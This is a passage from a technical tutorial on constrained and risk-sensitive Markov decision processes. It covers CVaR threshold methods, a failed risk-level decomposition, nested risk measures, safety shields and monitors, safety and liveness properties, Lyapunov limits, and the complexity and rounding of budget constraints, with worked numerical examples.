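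The outer search can stop at the wrong threshold. For a single policy, the value to minimise is a convex function of $s$, but taking the best policy at each $s$ can produce a function that isn't convex. In the example it rises from 10.6 to 11 as $s$ goes from 10 to 10.5, stays flat until 11 and then rises again. A search that starts on the flat stretch and looks only at nearby thresholds will stop there and return the sure cost. Bäuerle and Ott note that each threshold requires solving a whole decision problem, though a bound on how quickly the function can change limits the number of thresholds to try. A table that covers all remaining thresholds on a fine enough grid serves every starting $s$, much as one table of hours left solved the three jobs for every limit.

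The method has been applied to a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. To maximize the average final amount, the gambler should stake everything each time, which leaves either 160 units or nothing. The policy that maximizes the average of the worst 51% of outcomes averaged 12.31 units over the worst 51% of 100,000 simulated runs, compared with zero for staking everything. When the criterion was the worst 2.5% of outcomes, the best policy was never to bet.

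The same formula handles a cap. CVaR is at most $B$ exactly when some threshold satisfies

$$s + \tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C-s,0)] \le B.$$

For a fixed $s$, this caps the expected excess at $q(B - s)$, which the multiplier method can enforce with the running threshold in the state. A cap on CVaR also guarantees that the cost exceeds $B$ with probability at most $q$, so it can replace a chance constraint when the planner wants to limit the size of an overrun too.

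### A popular decomposition that fails

A remaining threshold can be any real number, and the table may have to cover a wide range. In 2015, Chow and co-workers proposed a more compact record, the *risk level*, which is the fraction of outcomes in the current branch that belong to the tail. It always lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, it starts at 0.5 and becomes 1 after a first cost of 10. Researchers used risk levels in many later methods, believing that a fine enough grid of them would give the optimal policy.

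Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this is false no matter how fine the grid is. Their counterexample uses rewards instead of costs, so the worst half is the lowest half. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the decision-maker chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives $-50$ with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

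With the sure 0, the lowest half of outcomes consists of all the visits to state 1, and averages 0. With the gamble it contains the losses of 50, which have an overall probability of 0.2, and enough of the 10s to fill the half. The average is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14.$$

The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the decomposition returns 4.

The error arises because the decomposition lets the action in state 1 depend on $\zeta$, the share of the tail that lies in that state. For a fixed policy, CVaR is the lowest value over all possible shares, and this result by Pflug and Pichler still holds. The sure 0 has the value $10 - 10\zeta$, which is lowest at $\zeta = 1$. The gamble has the larger of $10 - 60\zeta$ and $90\zeta - 50$, which is lowest at $\zeta = 0.4$. The decomposition takes the value of the sure 0 for shares below 0.6 and that of the gamble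 for shares above, and the lowest point of that combination is 4. A real policy must fix the action in state 1 first, and the action then determines which outcomes form the tail.

At a share of 0.6 the two actions tie, so a program could return the gamble and report its value as 4 when the true value is $-14$. Hau and colleagues list several published algorithms whose claims of optimality fail for this reason, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that keep track of the running total, such as Bäuerle and Ott's, are unaffected. A decomposition by risk level does work for value-at-risk, because its formula takes the highest value over all divisions of the risk, and the order of two maximisations can be swapped without error.

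*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the failure to how the recursion evaluates policies whose actions depend on the risk level. The recursion can assign such a policy a better value than its true CVaR, because the shares it uses at different steps may not fit together into one tail. Godbout and Durand also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level. They advise computing a separate policy for each level of interest, as the threshold method does.

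### Variance

A cap on the variance of the total reward $R$, $\mathbb{E}[R^2] - (\mathbb{E}[R])^2$, raises a different difficulty. With the running total in the state, $\mathbb{E}[R]$ and $\mathbb{E}[R^2]$ are both averages of quantities known at the last step, but the square of the mean is not an average. Fixing the mean at a target $m$ avoids this. A variance of at most $v$ then requires $\mathbb{E}[R] = m$ and $\mathbb{E}[R^2] \le v + m^2$, two ordinary constraints on averages, each with its own multiplier. An outer search tries different values of $m$.

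This can be very slow when there are many possible totals. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that maximising the mean reward under a variance cap is NP-hard in some cases and strongly NP-hard in others. Strongly NP-hard problems are hard even when all the numbers are small. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the finite-horizon problem as still lacking an efficient approach. Variance is also a doubtful measure of danger because it counts unusually good outcomes against a policy, and capping it can require deliberate waste, as in Chow and Pavone's example.

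### Nested risk measures

Instead of repairing the recursion for a given measure of risk, one can choose a measure that is recursive from the start. Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, derives such recursions for problems with a finite horizon and for discounted problems that never end. A *nested risk measure* replaces the expectation in the Bellman equation with a one-step measure of risk $\rho$, such as the average of the worst half:

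$$V_t(x) = \min_a \{\, c_t(x,a) + \rho(V_{t+1}(x')) \,\}.$$

If $\rho$ never falls when a cost rises, a better tail can't make the whole worse, and the pasting argument holds on the original state. The resulting policies are time consistent.

However, the final value no longer describes the total cost in a simple way. In the example with a first cost of 0 or 10, the nested measure at the second step is 1.2 for the uncertain cost and 1 for the sure cost, so the policy takes the sure cost in both branches. The possible totals are then 1 and 11, and the worst half averages 11, which is 0.4 higher than it would be under a policy that minimised that average directly.

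Nesting also makes the measure more cautious with each added step. Suppose that each of ten fair coin flips costs 1 on heads and nothing on tails. The nested measure averages the worst half of outcomes at each step, which is always heads, so it adds 1 per flip and gives 10, a total that occurs once in 1,024 runs. The average over the worst half of the totals is only about 6.2. A planner who caps the nested measure at 8 would reject these ten flips, although the total exceeds 8 in only about 1% of runs.

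## Rules that must hold at every step

When no failure is acceptable, people usually state a rule that must hold at every moment, such as "the car must not hit the barrier" or "the tank must not overflow." The recursion can enforce such a rule exactly, without a multiplier or an allowance, if we can tell from each trajectory alone whether it broke the rule and the state contains everything about the past that the rule depends on. Besides the actions that break the rule immediately, the recursion must also forbid those that can lead to a state where every action breaks it.

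### Braking in time

A car approaches a barrier. The state is its distance $d$ from the barrier and its speed $v$, both whole numbers. At each step the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the distance then falls by the new speed. The rule is that $d$ must never be negative.

This rule concerns only the current state, so it needs no record. Forbidding actions that would make the next distance negative is not enough to enforce it, because a crash can become unavoidable while the distance is still positive. For example, at distance 2 and speed 3, braking as hard as possible reduces the speed to 2 and brings the car to distance 0, which is allowed. Braking as hard as possible again reduces the speed to 1, but brings the car to distance $-1$.

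A car that brakes at every step from speed $v$ travels

$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

before it stops. If the drive can last long enough for the car to stop, a state is therefore viable exactly when $d \ge v(v-1)/2$. At speed 3 the car needs a distance of 3.

Most problems have no such formula, but a backward pass finds the viable states. Let $K_t$ be the set of viable states at step $t$:

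1. Start with $K_{T+1}$, which contains every state that obeys the rule.
2. Put a state in $K_t$ if it obeys the rule and has some action after which every possible next state lies in $K_{t+1}$.
3. Repeat back to the first step.

For the car, the pass gives the smallest viable distance at each speed:

| Speed | No steps left | One step left | Two steps left | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
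| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Checking the next distance is equivalent to using the column for one step left. If the car's top speed is 4, the numbers stop changing after three passes, so the last column also applies to a drive with no fixed end. The same happens in any problem with finitely many states whose rule and dynamics stay fixed over time, because each pass can only remove states from the set.

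An *action filter* allows an action only if every possible next state is viable. Here it allows a new speed $v'$ when $d \ge v'(v'+1)/2$. At distance 6 and speed 3, the driver may stay at speed 3, which needs a distance of 6, but may not accelerate to 4, which needs 10. The simpler check would allow the acceleration. The car would then be at distance 2 with speed 4, and it would hit the barrier on the next step.

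Backward induction then maximises over the allowed actions only. This excludes no policy that satisfies the rule with certainty, because such a policy can never enter a state that isn't viable. A policy that uses only allowed actions can always continue to satisfy the rule, because each of these actions leads to a state with at least one allowed action.

Jones and Peet compute the same set with a recursion over numbers. Let $g_t(x)$ be positive when state $x$ breaks the rule at time $t$, and zero or negative otherwise. The smallest achievable value of the worst violation is

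$$V_t(x) = \min_a \max\{\, g_t(x),\; V_{t+1}(x') \,\}, \qquad V_{T+1}(x) = g_{T+1}(x),$$

and a state is viable when $V_t(x) \le 0$. With $g = -d$, distance 2 at speed 3 has a value of 1, because even the best plan ends one unit past the barrier. In a random problem, one replaces $V_{t+1}(x')$ with its largest value over the possible next states. The earlier difficulty with maxima under chance does not arise, since this recursion takes no average.

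### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, attach such a filter, which they call a *shield*, to a learning system. They find the viable states by solving a game in which the environment may choose any outcome the model allows. The solution depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are, so a coarse model is enough as long as it includes everything the real system can do.

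One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre always flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The model treats any level below 1 litre or above 99 litres as unsafe. The resulting shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 litres could be added before the valve may close again. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because after the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before it may open again.

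Two filters built separately can contradict each other. Suppose one enforces only the limits on the level and the other only the valve's timing. At 97 litres, the level filter lets the valve open, because the level after one second will be at most 99 and the valve could then close. If the level reaches 99, the level filter requires the valve to close, but the timing filter requires it to stay open for two more seconds, so no action passes both. The backward pass therefore has to cover all the rules together.

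Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible for a given model. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the events so far, that action would have a positive probability of leading to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. But if the model is too cautious, the shield can still rule out useful behaviour. If the car's brakes could fail independently at every step, no moving car would be viable on an endless drive, because any number of failures in a row would be possible. Limiting the probability of a crash would then be more useful than requiring that a crash be impossible.

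A shield can remove unsafe actions before the learner chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement also works with a finished policy that was designed without the shield, but the result may be far from the best safe policy, as it was for the worker who planned seven hours of jobs and then accepted only those that still fitted into four. To find the best safe policy, the recursion must apply the filter at every step. Alshiekh and colleagues note that if a learner is only penalized for unsafe choices, its final policy may still contain them, so the shield has to stay on.

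### Rules about the past

The valve's timing rule depends on how long ago the setting last changed, so the state must include a small record of that time. *Safety properties* are the general class of rules that a step-by-step check can monitor. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) call a rule on infinite trajectories a safety property if every trajectory that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. "Never overflow" and "keep the valve open for at least three seconds" are both safety properties, because once an overflow or an early closing occurs, nothing later can undo the violation.

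In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considers monitors that watch a program run and stop it just before it breaks a rule. He shows that they can enforce only safety properties, because they must decide without knowing what the program would do later or what it does in other runs. Basin et al. (2012) note that history-based access rules, which allow or refuse an operation based on earlier ones, are safety properties.

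A safety property may still need a record of unlimited size. Suppose each step produces one event from a finite list, such as "read", "send" or "wait". A finite record has a finite set of possible values, a starting value, an update that depends only on the old value and the latest event, and a list of the values that mean the rule is unbroken. Such a record is a finite automaton, and a set of finite sequences that some finite automaton recognises is called a *regular language*. A safety property therefore has a finite record exactly when the histories that have not yet broken it form a regular language.

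Counting the equivalence classes of histories from the section on running records shows whether a rule qualifies:

- If there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the values of the record.
- If there are infinitely many, any finite record must merge two of them, so it gives the wrong answer for some continuation.

This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory. It assumes that events can occur in any order and that the update is the same at every step. The recursion sometimes needs a smaller record than the theorem implies. For example, a ban on sending at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is not regular, but it needs no record because the recursion already has a separate table for each step. With a fixed horizon, a finite record is enough for any rule, and what matters in practice is how quickly that record grows as the horizon lengthens.

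Some definitions require a finite record. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) counts a rule as a safety specification only if an automaton with finitely many states recognises it. Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states, so they can also count without limit.

### A confidential file

One of Schneider's examples is a two-state automaton that forbids a program from sending messages once it has read a file. Suppose an office has a milder rule, under which someone who has read a confidential file may send nothing outside until cleared. The automaton for this rule also needs two states, and the table shows how each event changes the current state.

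| Record | Read the file | Send outside | Receive clearance | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Restricted | Free | Free | Free |
| Restricted | Restricted | Forbidden | Free | Restricted |

The *product MDP* pairs each state of the original problem with each state of the automaton, which serves as the record in the augmented state. The original probabilities determine the next physical state, the event determines the next record, and forbidden actions are removed.

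Suppose that an analyst in this office has three steps:

- At the first step, the analyst can read a confidential file, which is worth 3, or skip it.
- At the second, the analyst can send a report outside, which is worth 3, or ask for clearance, which the office grants 80% of the time.
- At the third, the analyst can send another report, which is worth 5.

The analyst can also wait at any step.

| Step | Record | Best action | Value |
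|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Free | Send | 5 |
| Third | Restricted | Wait | 0 |
| Second | Free | Send | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Second | Restricted | Ask for clearance | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| First | Free | Skip the file | 0 + 8 = 8 |

Reading the file would give $3 + 4 = 7$, so the analyst skips it. A recursion that ignored the rule would give reading a value of $3 + 8 = 11$. An analyst who followed that recursion would read the file, and if the office then blocked the unlawful messages, would fail to send either report and finish with 3.

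The product also shows which actions lead to dead ends. Suppose the second report must go out at the third step. An analyst who is restricted at that step has no lawful action. An analyst who is restricted at the second step is not viable either, because the office may refuse clearance. The filter must therefore forbid reading the file at the first step, although the automaton allows it.

The automaton can respond only to events that the program recognises. If nobody has marked a summary of the file as confidential and the analyst reads that summary, the record stays at "free" and the filter allows the message.

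### Counting and eventual success

Some rules need a counter whose range grows with the length of the run. Suppose a program must never have sent more messages than it has received. If it has received five more than it has sent, it may send five in a row, but with a surplus of four it may send only four. Each possible surplus therefore forms its own class, so no finite record works for runs of every length. Over $T$ steps the surplus takes at most $T+1$ values, so a running record can hold it. But a limit of three messages in total needs only the counts 0 to 3, however long the run is.

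In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) point out that labelling individual states as safe or unsafe misses rules such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed, so they label trajectories instead. However, they fit a function of the state alone to those labels, and it cannot distinguish cars whose average speeds so far differ unless the state includes a running record. The function can describe how often a policy breaks the limit but cannot serve as an exact filter.

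A filter that checks each step can fail to enforce a rule that requires something to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider call a rule a *liveness property* if every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it. "The van must visit the depot at some point" is an example. On an endless trip, the driver can keep postponing the visit without any step breaking the rule, so the filter never intervenes.

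A requirement that something eventually happen can be enforced at every step if it is given a deadline. Schneider discusses a requirement that no user be denied a resource forever. This is not a safety property, but a fixed limit on how long any user waits is, and a record of the waiting time is enough to check it. In a problem with a fixed horizon, the last step is already a deadline, so the recursion can give a value of $-\infty$ to any final state in which the van hasn't visited the depot.

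Alpern and Schneider prove that every rule about single trajectories combines a safety property and a liveness property. In the office example, sending nothing before clearance is a safety property. Also requiring that clearance eventually come would add a liveness property. They show in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986) that one can identify both parts from the structure of the automaton that specifies the rule.

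### Rules that compare trajectories

The office's rule limits when the analyst can send messages, but its purpose is to keep outsiders from learning what the file contains. Suppose that the file holds one secret digit, 0 or 1, and that the analyst then sends a digit outside. Compare three policies:

| Policy | Message if the secret is 0 | Message if the secret is 1 | Reveals the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
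| Always send 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Always send 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Send the secret | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Each trajectory of the third policy can also occur under one of the first two. For example, a secret of 1 followed by a message of 1 can occur under "always send 1", which reveals nothing about the secret. A check that accepts every trajectory of the two harmless policies therefore also accepts every trajectory of the harmful third policy, even if more of the trajectory is recorded.

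*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008) defines a property as a set of trajectories and a *hyperproperty* as a set of properties. Whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty therefore depends on the whole set of trajectories the system can produce. The paper's main example is secure information flow. Whether a policy meets a cap on its average cost also depends on the whole set of trajectories, and on their probabilities.

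A filter can create a leak. If the analyst sends a random digit, either message can follow either secret, so outsiders learn nothing about the secret. If a filter then blocks every message that differs from the secret, each remaining message reveals it. Filtering can't violate a safety property, because removing trajectories from a system never introduces a bad one.

Enforcing a stricter safety property can prevent the leak. Banning all messages after the file is read would work, but it also bans "always send 1", which is harmless. Schneider notes that monitors presented as protection against information leaks work this way, by enforcing a stricter property. Another approach is to compare the messages in two trajectories, one for each secret. This can test a finished policy, but an ordinary recursion over such pairs would let the action in one trajectory depend on the secret in the other,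 which the analyst could never observe.

### Replacing a total budget with step limits

Designers sometimes replace a budget for the whole trajectory with a separate limit for each step. These limits fit the original recursion, and if their sum is no more than the budget, the total stays within it. However, they can also exclude good policies.

Suppose the budget is 4 and the first step costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. The second step is a choice between an option worth 5 that costs 4 and one worth 2 that costs 2.

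| Limit on the second step | After a first cost of 0 | After a first cost of 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | Earn 2 | Earn 2 | 2 |
| Budget minus the first cost | Earn 5 | Earn 2 | 3.5 |

A fixed limit must be safe after the highest first cost, so it can be at most 2. The adaptive limit uses the unspent budget, and both policies keep every trajectory within 4. If the larger option were worth 100 instead of 5, the adaptive limit would earn 51 on average, while the fixed limit would still earn 2.

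When nothing is random, some fixed set of limits always permits the best plan, because each limit can be set to what that plan uses. In the three-job problem, limits of 0, 2 and 2 hours let the worker earn the best total of 9. But someone who doesn't yet know the best plan may choose limits that rule it out. Dividing the four hours equally gives 80 minutes per job, which is too short for any of them.

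Adaptive limits must also reserve enough for later costs that cannot be avoided. Let $m_t(x)$ be the smallest worst-case cost from state $x$ to the end:

$$m_t(x) = \min_a \max_{c,\,x'} \{\, c + m_{t+1}(x') \,\}, \qquad m_{T+1}(x) = 0,$$

where the maximum covers every possible cost and next state. If costs are never negative, an augmented state with $z$ already spent is viable exactly when $z + m_t(x) \le B$. An action is allowed if $z + c + m_{t+1}(x') \le B$ for all its possible outcomes. For example, if a third step always cost 1 and the budget were 5, the limits on the second step would still be 4 and 2, although 5 or 3 would remain unspent. This condition also removes the dead ends that McMahan and Zhu's forward pass can leave in its lists.

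Separate limits on the risk of failure at each step have the same weakness as fixed cost limits, and they also have the double counting in the union bound.

### Lyapunov limits

To enforce a cap on *expected* total cost, one can choose a separate limit for each state. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) does this with a *Lyapunov function* $L(x)$, which is a ceiling on the expected cost from state $x$ to the end of the run. The idea comes from control theory, where a Lyapunov function measures something like energy that a stable system gradually loses.

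The ceiling at the starting state must be at most the cap $B$, and the ceiling is zero once the run has ended. In every other state, the policy may choose any action probabilities $\pi(a \mid x)$ that satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\{\, c(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[L(x')] \,\} \le L(x).$$

Under this condition, the expected cost of a step can't exceed the expected fall in the ceiling. Adding up the steps shows that the expected total cost can't exceed the starting ceiling, which is at most $B$. Each condition involves only one state and the states that can follow it, so backward induction works on the original state.

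The guarantee holds on average but not for each trajectory. In the budget example, suppose that the cap of 4 applies to the expected cost and that the state does not record the first cost. The first step costs 1 on average, so the second can cost at most 3 on average. The policy can then choose each option with probability ½ and earn 3.5, the same as the adaptive limit, but its total cost is 6 in a quarter of runs.

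Choosing the ceilings is the difficult part, and *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) describes this as a major shortcoming of earlier Lyapunov methods. The best choice is the expected future cost of an optimal policy, because the conditions then permit that policy, but finding it would require solving the problem first. Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already meets the cap. They take its expected future cost from each state as a first ceiling, then raise the ceilings by distributing the unused part of the cap. They find the best policy under these ceilings, use it as the next baseline, and repeat. Every policy in the sequence meets the cap, and in their policy-iteration method none performs worse than the one before.

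The result can still fall short of the optimum, as in the example of the two roads with different returns. Under the average cap of 1.5, the best plan there was to pay the maximum toll of 2 units in the north, where tolls earn more, and 1 unit in the south, for a reward of 3.5.

Suppose the baseline pays no tolls. One of Chow and colleagues' rules divides the unused cap evenly over the expected number of steps. Each run visits two states, the fork and one road, so the first ceiling on each road is 0.75. The next is 1.125, and with repeated passes the ceilings on both roads approach 1.5, so the reward approaches 3. Once the cap is used up, the method can't lower the ceiling on the south road to raise it on the north road, whereas a promised allowance makes that exchange possible.

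Their linear program distributes the unused cap differently, by maximising the sum of the amounts added across states. This puts everything on the state that the baseline visits least often. The two roads tie here, so the result depends on how the program breaks the tie:

- If it favours the north road first and the south road next, the driver pays 2 in the north and 1 in the south and earns 3.5.
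- If it favours the south road first and the north road next, the driver pays 2 in the south and 1 in the north and earns 2.5.

Chow and colleagues prove that certain ceilings permit an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to that policy. They acknowledge that this closeness is hard to verify and that their practical algorithms have no guarantee of optimality. Piunovskiy and Mao in 2000, and Chen and Blankenship in 2004, had already applied dynamic programming to constrained problems of this kind by enlarging the state, although Chow and colleagues describe their theorem as, to their knowledge, the first to connect such problems with Bellman's principle.

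In a planning experiment, Chow and colleagues simulated a vehicle crossing a 25-by-25 grid, with a cap of five passes through obstacles on average. Each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction, and they varied the density of obstacles. Replacing the cap with stricter constraints, including limits on single steps, gave policies that met the original cap but were hardly better than the cautious baseline. The Lyapunov version of policy iteration met the cap at every density and performed well. The Lyapunov version of value iteration also met it, but performed worse as obstacles became denser. The multiplier method came close to the optimum in most settings but began to break the cap at high densities, which Chow and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

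The proof requires exact ceilings, so when a neural network estimates them, the guarantee depends on the size of the network's errors. According to *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), the method also does not extend directly to actions that can take any value in a range, such as steering angles. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes later versions that adjust either the policy's parameters or each proposed action until the Lyapunov condition holds. Adjusting each action resembles using a shield, but the guarantee still concerns expected cost.

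### Checking a claimed encoding

Someone may claim that a list of allowed actions, with or without a record, enforces a safety rule exactly. These checks can expose an error:

1. **Look for a shared trajectory.** Find a trajectory that both an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one can produce. If every trajectory of the unacceptable policy is shared in this way, no check on single trajectories can enforce the rule.
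2. **Find the moment of failure.** Take a trajectory that breaks the rule and identify the first step after which nothing could repair it. If there is no such step, ask for a deadline.
3. **Test the record.** Apply the continuation test to histories that share an augmented state. A single failure shows that the record is incomplete.
4. **Look for dead ends.** Confirm that every state the filter permits has an allowed action, whatever outcomes chance produces, when all the rules apply together.
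5. **Compare the lists on a small instance.** Write out every lawful policy and every policy that the filter permits. A permitted policy that breaks the rule is a safety error. A lawful policy that is missing means that the encoding is stricter than the rule and may lose reward.
6. **Check the model and the labels.** List the outcomes that the model treats as impossible, and ask whether the program can recognise every event in the rule before it next has to act.
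7. **Find out when the filter applies.** If it only corrects a finished plan, compare the result with a plan that used the filter from the start.
8. **Read the guarantee.** A bound on expected cost does not show that each trajectory stays within the budget.

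## Keeping the enlarged problem small enough to solve

Adding a record, an allowance or a demand to the state multiplies the number of entries in the recursion's table. Simple arithmetic before writing any code will usually show whether the table is manageable. If it isn't, some methods shrink it without loss, while others give up a little reward or let the policy slightly exceed its allowance.

### Estimating the size

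With $H$ steps, $S$ physical states and at most $D$ values of the record at any step, the table has at most $HSD$ entries, and only $D$ is hard to estimate. For a cap $B$ on a total that never falls, there are two upper limits:

- If every cost is a multiple of some unit $u$, at most $B/u + 1$ totals fit within the budget.
- If each step can add any of $m$ different costs, there are at most $m^h$ totals after $h$ steps.

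The number of totals to track can't exceed the number the time unit allows or the number of ways to choose among the earlier jobs, whichever is smaller. For the worker with thirty jobs and a limit of forty hours, timing the jobs to the minute instead of the hour raises the number of possible totals from 41 to 2,401. Timing them to the microsecond would allow 144 billion, but the worker can reach the last job with at most $2^{29}$ totals, or about 537 million, because each of the 29 earlier jobs is either done or skipped. With separate budgets, the numbers of levels multiply, so two budgets with 101 levels each need 10,201 combinations and five need about 10.5 billion.

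For costs written with $k$ binary digits of precision, McMahan and Zhu prove that one budget has at most $H2^{k+1}$ totals. They add that computers use fixed precision, so their exact method takes polynomial time on any real system. This guarantee is little help in practice, because standard floating-point numbers have 53 significant binary digits, which makes the bound about $1.8 \times 10^{16}H$. McMahan and Zhu acknowledge that the method can require a prohibitive amount of computation when $k$ is large.

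Floating-point rounding also causes errors. 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a program with a budget of 0.3 rejects a plan that exactly meets it. Totals that should be equal can also get separate entries if their amounts were added in different orders. Storing each amount as a whole number of the smallest unit avoids both errors.

A trial run gives a better estimate than either limit. One can run the first few steps of the forward pass that lists reachable pairs of state and total, and count the pairs after each step. If the count doubles every time, the full table will probably be too large.

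Two reductions keep the solution exact. If every job takes a multiple of half an hour, the program can record the total in half-hours, and a limit of 4 hours 10 minutes is equivalent to one of 4 hours. The program can also merge all totals from which no policy can exceed the budget. If no step adds more than $c_{\max}$ and $h$ steps remain, these include every total of $B - hc_{\max}$ or less.

### Why no exact method is fast on every problem

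McMahan and Zhu turn any knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, into a decision problem with an anytime budget, one state and two actions. Each step considers one item, and accepting it earns its value and costs its weight, while declining it earns and costs nothing. A plan is a choice of items, and it stays within the budget exactly when the items are within the weight limit. Randomising cannot improve on the best plan under an anytime budget, so solving the decision problem solves the knapsack problem. The three jobs with a four-hour limit are a small example.

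The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for every anytime budget would imply that P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

An ordinary recursion can find a lawful policy for one budget by minimising the worst-case cost, but with two budgets even finding a lawful policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this with the *partition problem*, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose a loader must put each parcel into one of two vans as it arrives, and each van can carry at most half the total weight. Every lawful plan fills both vans completely, so finding one solves the partition problem. If the parcels weigh 3, 5, 6 and 4, each van can carry 9, and the loader has to put 3 and 6 in one van and 5 and 4 in the other.

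Accepting a lower reward doesn't help, because the hard part is finding any plan that satisfies the constraints. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best reward would still have to find such a plan whenever one existed.

These problems are hard only when the numbers are large. Adding one decimal digit to every cost makes the input slightly longer but multiplies the number of levels by ten. When costs and budgets are small whole numbers, the table stays small and the exact recursion is fast even for hundreds of steps. In the van example, each van has only ten possible loads, 0 to 9.

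### Rounding the costs

When the exact table is too large, McMahan and Zhu round each cost to a multiple of a grid width $\ell$, and the record adds up the rounded costs. Rounding adds an error of less than $\ell$ per step, so setting $\ell = \varepsilon/H$ keeps the total error over $H$ steps within $\varepsilon$. For 50 steps, a budget of 100 and a tolerance of 1, the width is 0.02 and the record has 5,001 levels, including zero. The number of levels doesn't depend on how many digits the original costs have.

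If the program rounds down, the recorded total never exceeds the true total. Every feasible policy stays available, so the recursion finds a policy that earns at least the true optimum but may overspend by up to $\varepsilon$. If the program rounds up, the recorded total is never below the true total, so the policy always keeps to the budget, but the rounding may have excluded better feasible policies.

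Suppose the three jobs are still worth 7, 5 and 4, with the same four-hour limit. The first job takes 3 hours and the second now takes 1 hour 50 minutes. The table compares two durations for the third job, with times rounded to half-hours.

| Third job | Second and third together | True best total | Rounding down | Rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 5 min | 3 h 55 min | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 h 15 min | 4 h 5 min | 7 | 9, but 5 minutes over | 7 |

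In both rows the last two jobs take 3.5 hours after rounding down and 4.5 after rounding up, so neither method distinguishes the rows. A five-minute grid would need only 49 levels and be exact, because every duration is a multiple of five minutes.

To keep strictly within the budget, McMahan and Zhu round down but lower the budget to $B - \varepsilon$. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy with a true budget of $B - \varepsilon$. Rounding up on the same grid never does worse, because it adds at most $\ell$ more per step than rounding down, or $\varepsilon$ in total, and so permits every policy that the lowered budget permits. In the first row, three steps on a half-hour grid give $\varepsilon = 1.5$ hours. With the budget lowered to 2.5 hours, the worker can do only the second job and earns 5, while rounding up earns 7.

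Rounding down also helps with two budgets. The loader can quickly find a plan that overloads each van by at most $\varepsilon$, if such a plan exists. Lowering both budgets would fail here, because the two vans together could no longer carry all the parcels.

If some costs are negative, a total can fall far below the budget and then climb back, so the grid has to cover the range from $B - Hc_{\max}$ to $B$. This takes about $H^2c_{\max}/\varepsilon$ levels, or 25,000 with 50 steps, a largest cost of 10 and a tolerance of 1. McMahan and Zhu prove that some bound on the largest cost is necessary, because if costs can be negative and very large compared with the budget, matching the optimal reward is NP-hard even with the overspending allowed.

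McMahan and Zhu timed the methods on knapsack problems with random rewards and costs between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. Rounding took about two seconds for 100 steps with a tolerance of 10% of the budget, and at most 0.0008 seconds with a tolerance of 100%. These times show how the table's size affects speed, but the runs don't test the quality of the policies, because the budget was at least as large as the number of steps and no plan could exceed it. With the 100% tolerance, the grid width was at least 1, so every cost rounded down to zero and the table had a single level.

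In a separate comparison with budgets of 0.1 and 10 and up to 50 steps, McMahan and Zhu ran both the version that may overspend and the strict version. The true optimum lies between the two results, which were close even in the worst of ten trials. The same comparison works for any problem, and a wide gap means the grid is too coarse to give a precise answer.

### Rounding the demands

The other option is to round rewards and leave costs exact, so that rounding errors cannot hide a violated cost limit. McMahan's method for deterministic policies does this by rounding the demands.

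For the method to run in polynomial time, the cost has to be *time-space-recursive*, a condition with two parts:

1. **Over time.** This is the requirement already given for demands: a program can compute the cost backwards, and a higher later cost never lowers it.
2. **Over next states.** At each step, the program can combine the costs from the possible next states by going through them one at a time and updating a single number. It then adds the cost of the current action.

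Three common constraints meet the condition:

| Constraint | Contribution of each next state | How to combine contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on expected cost | Its probability times its cost | Add them |
| Almost-sure cap | Its cost, if it can occur | Take the largest |
| Anytime cap | Its highest later total, if it can occur | Take the largest, or zero if that is higher |

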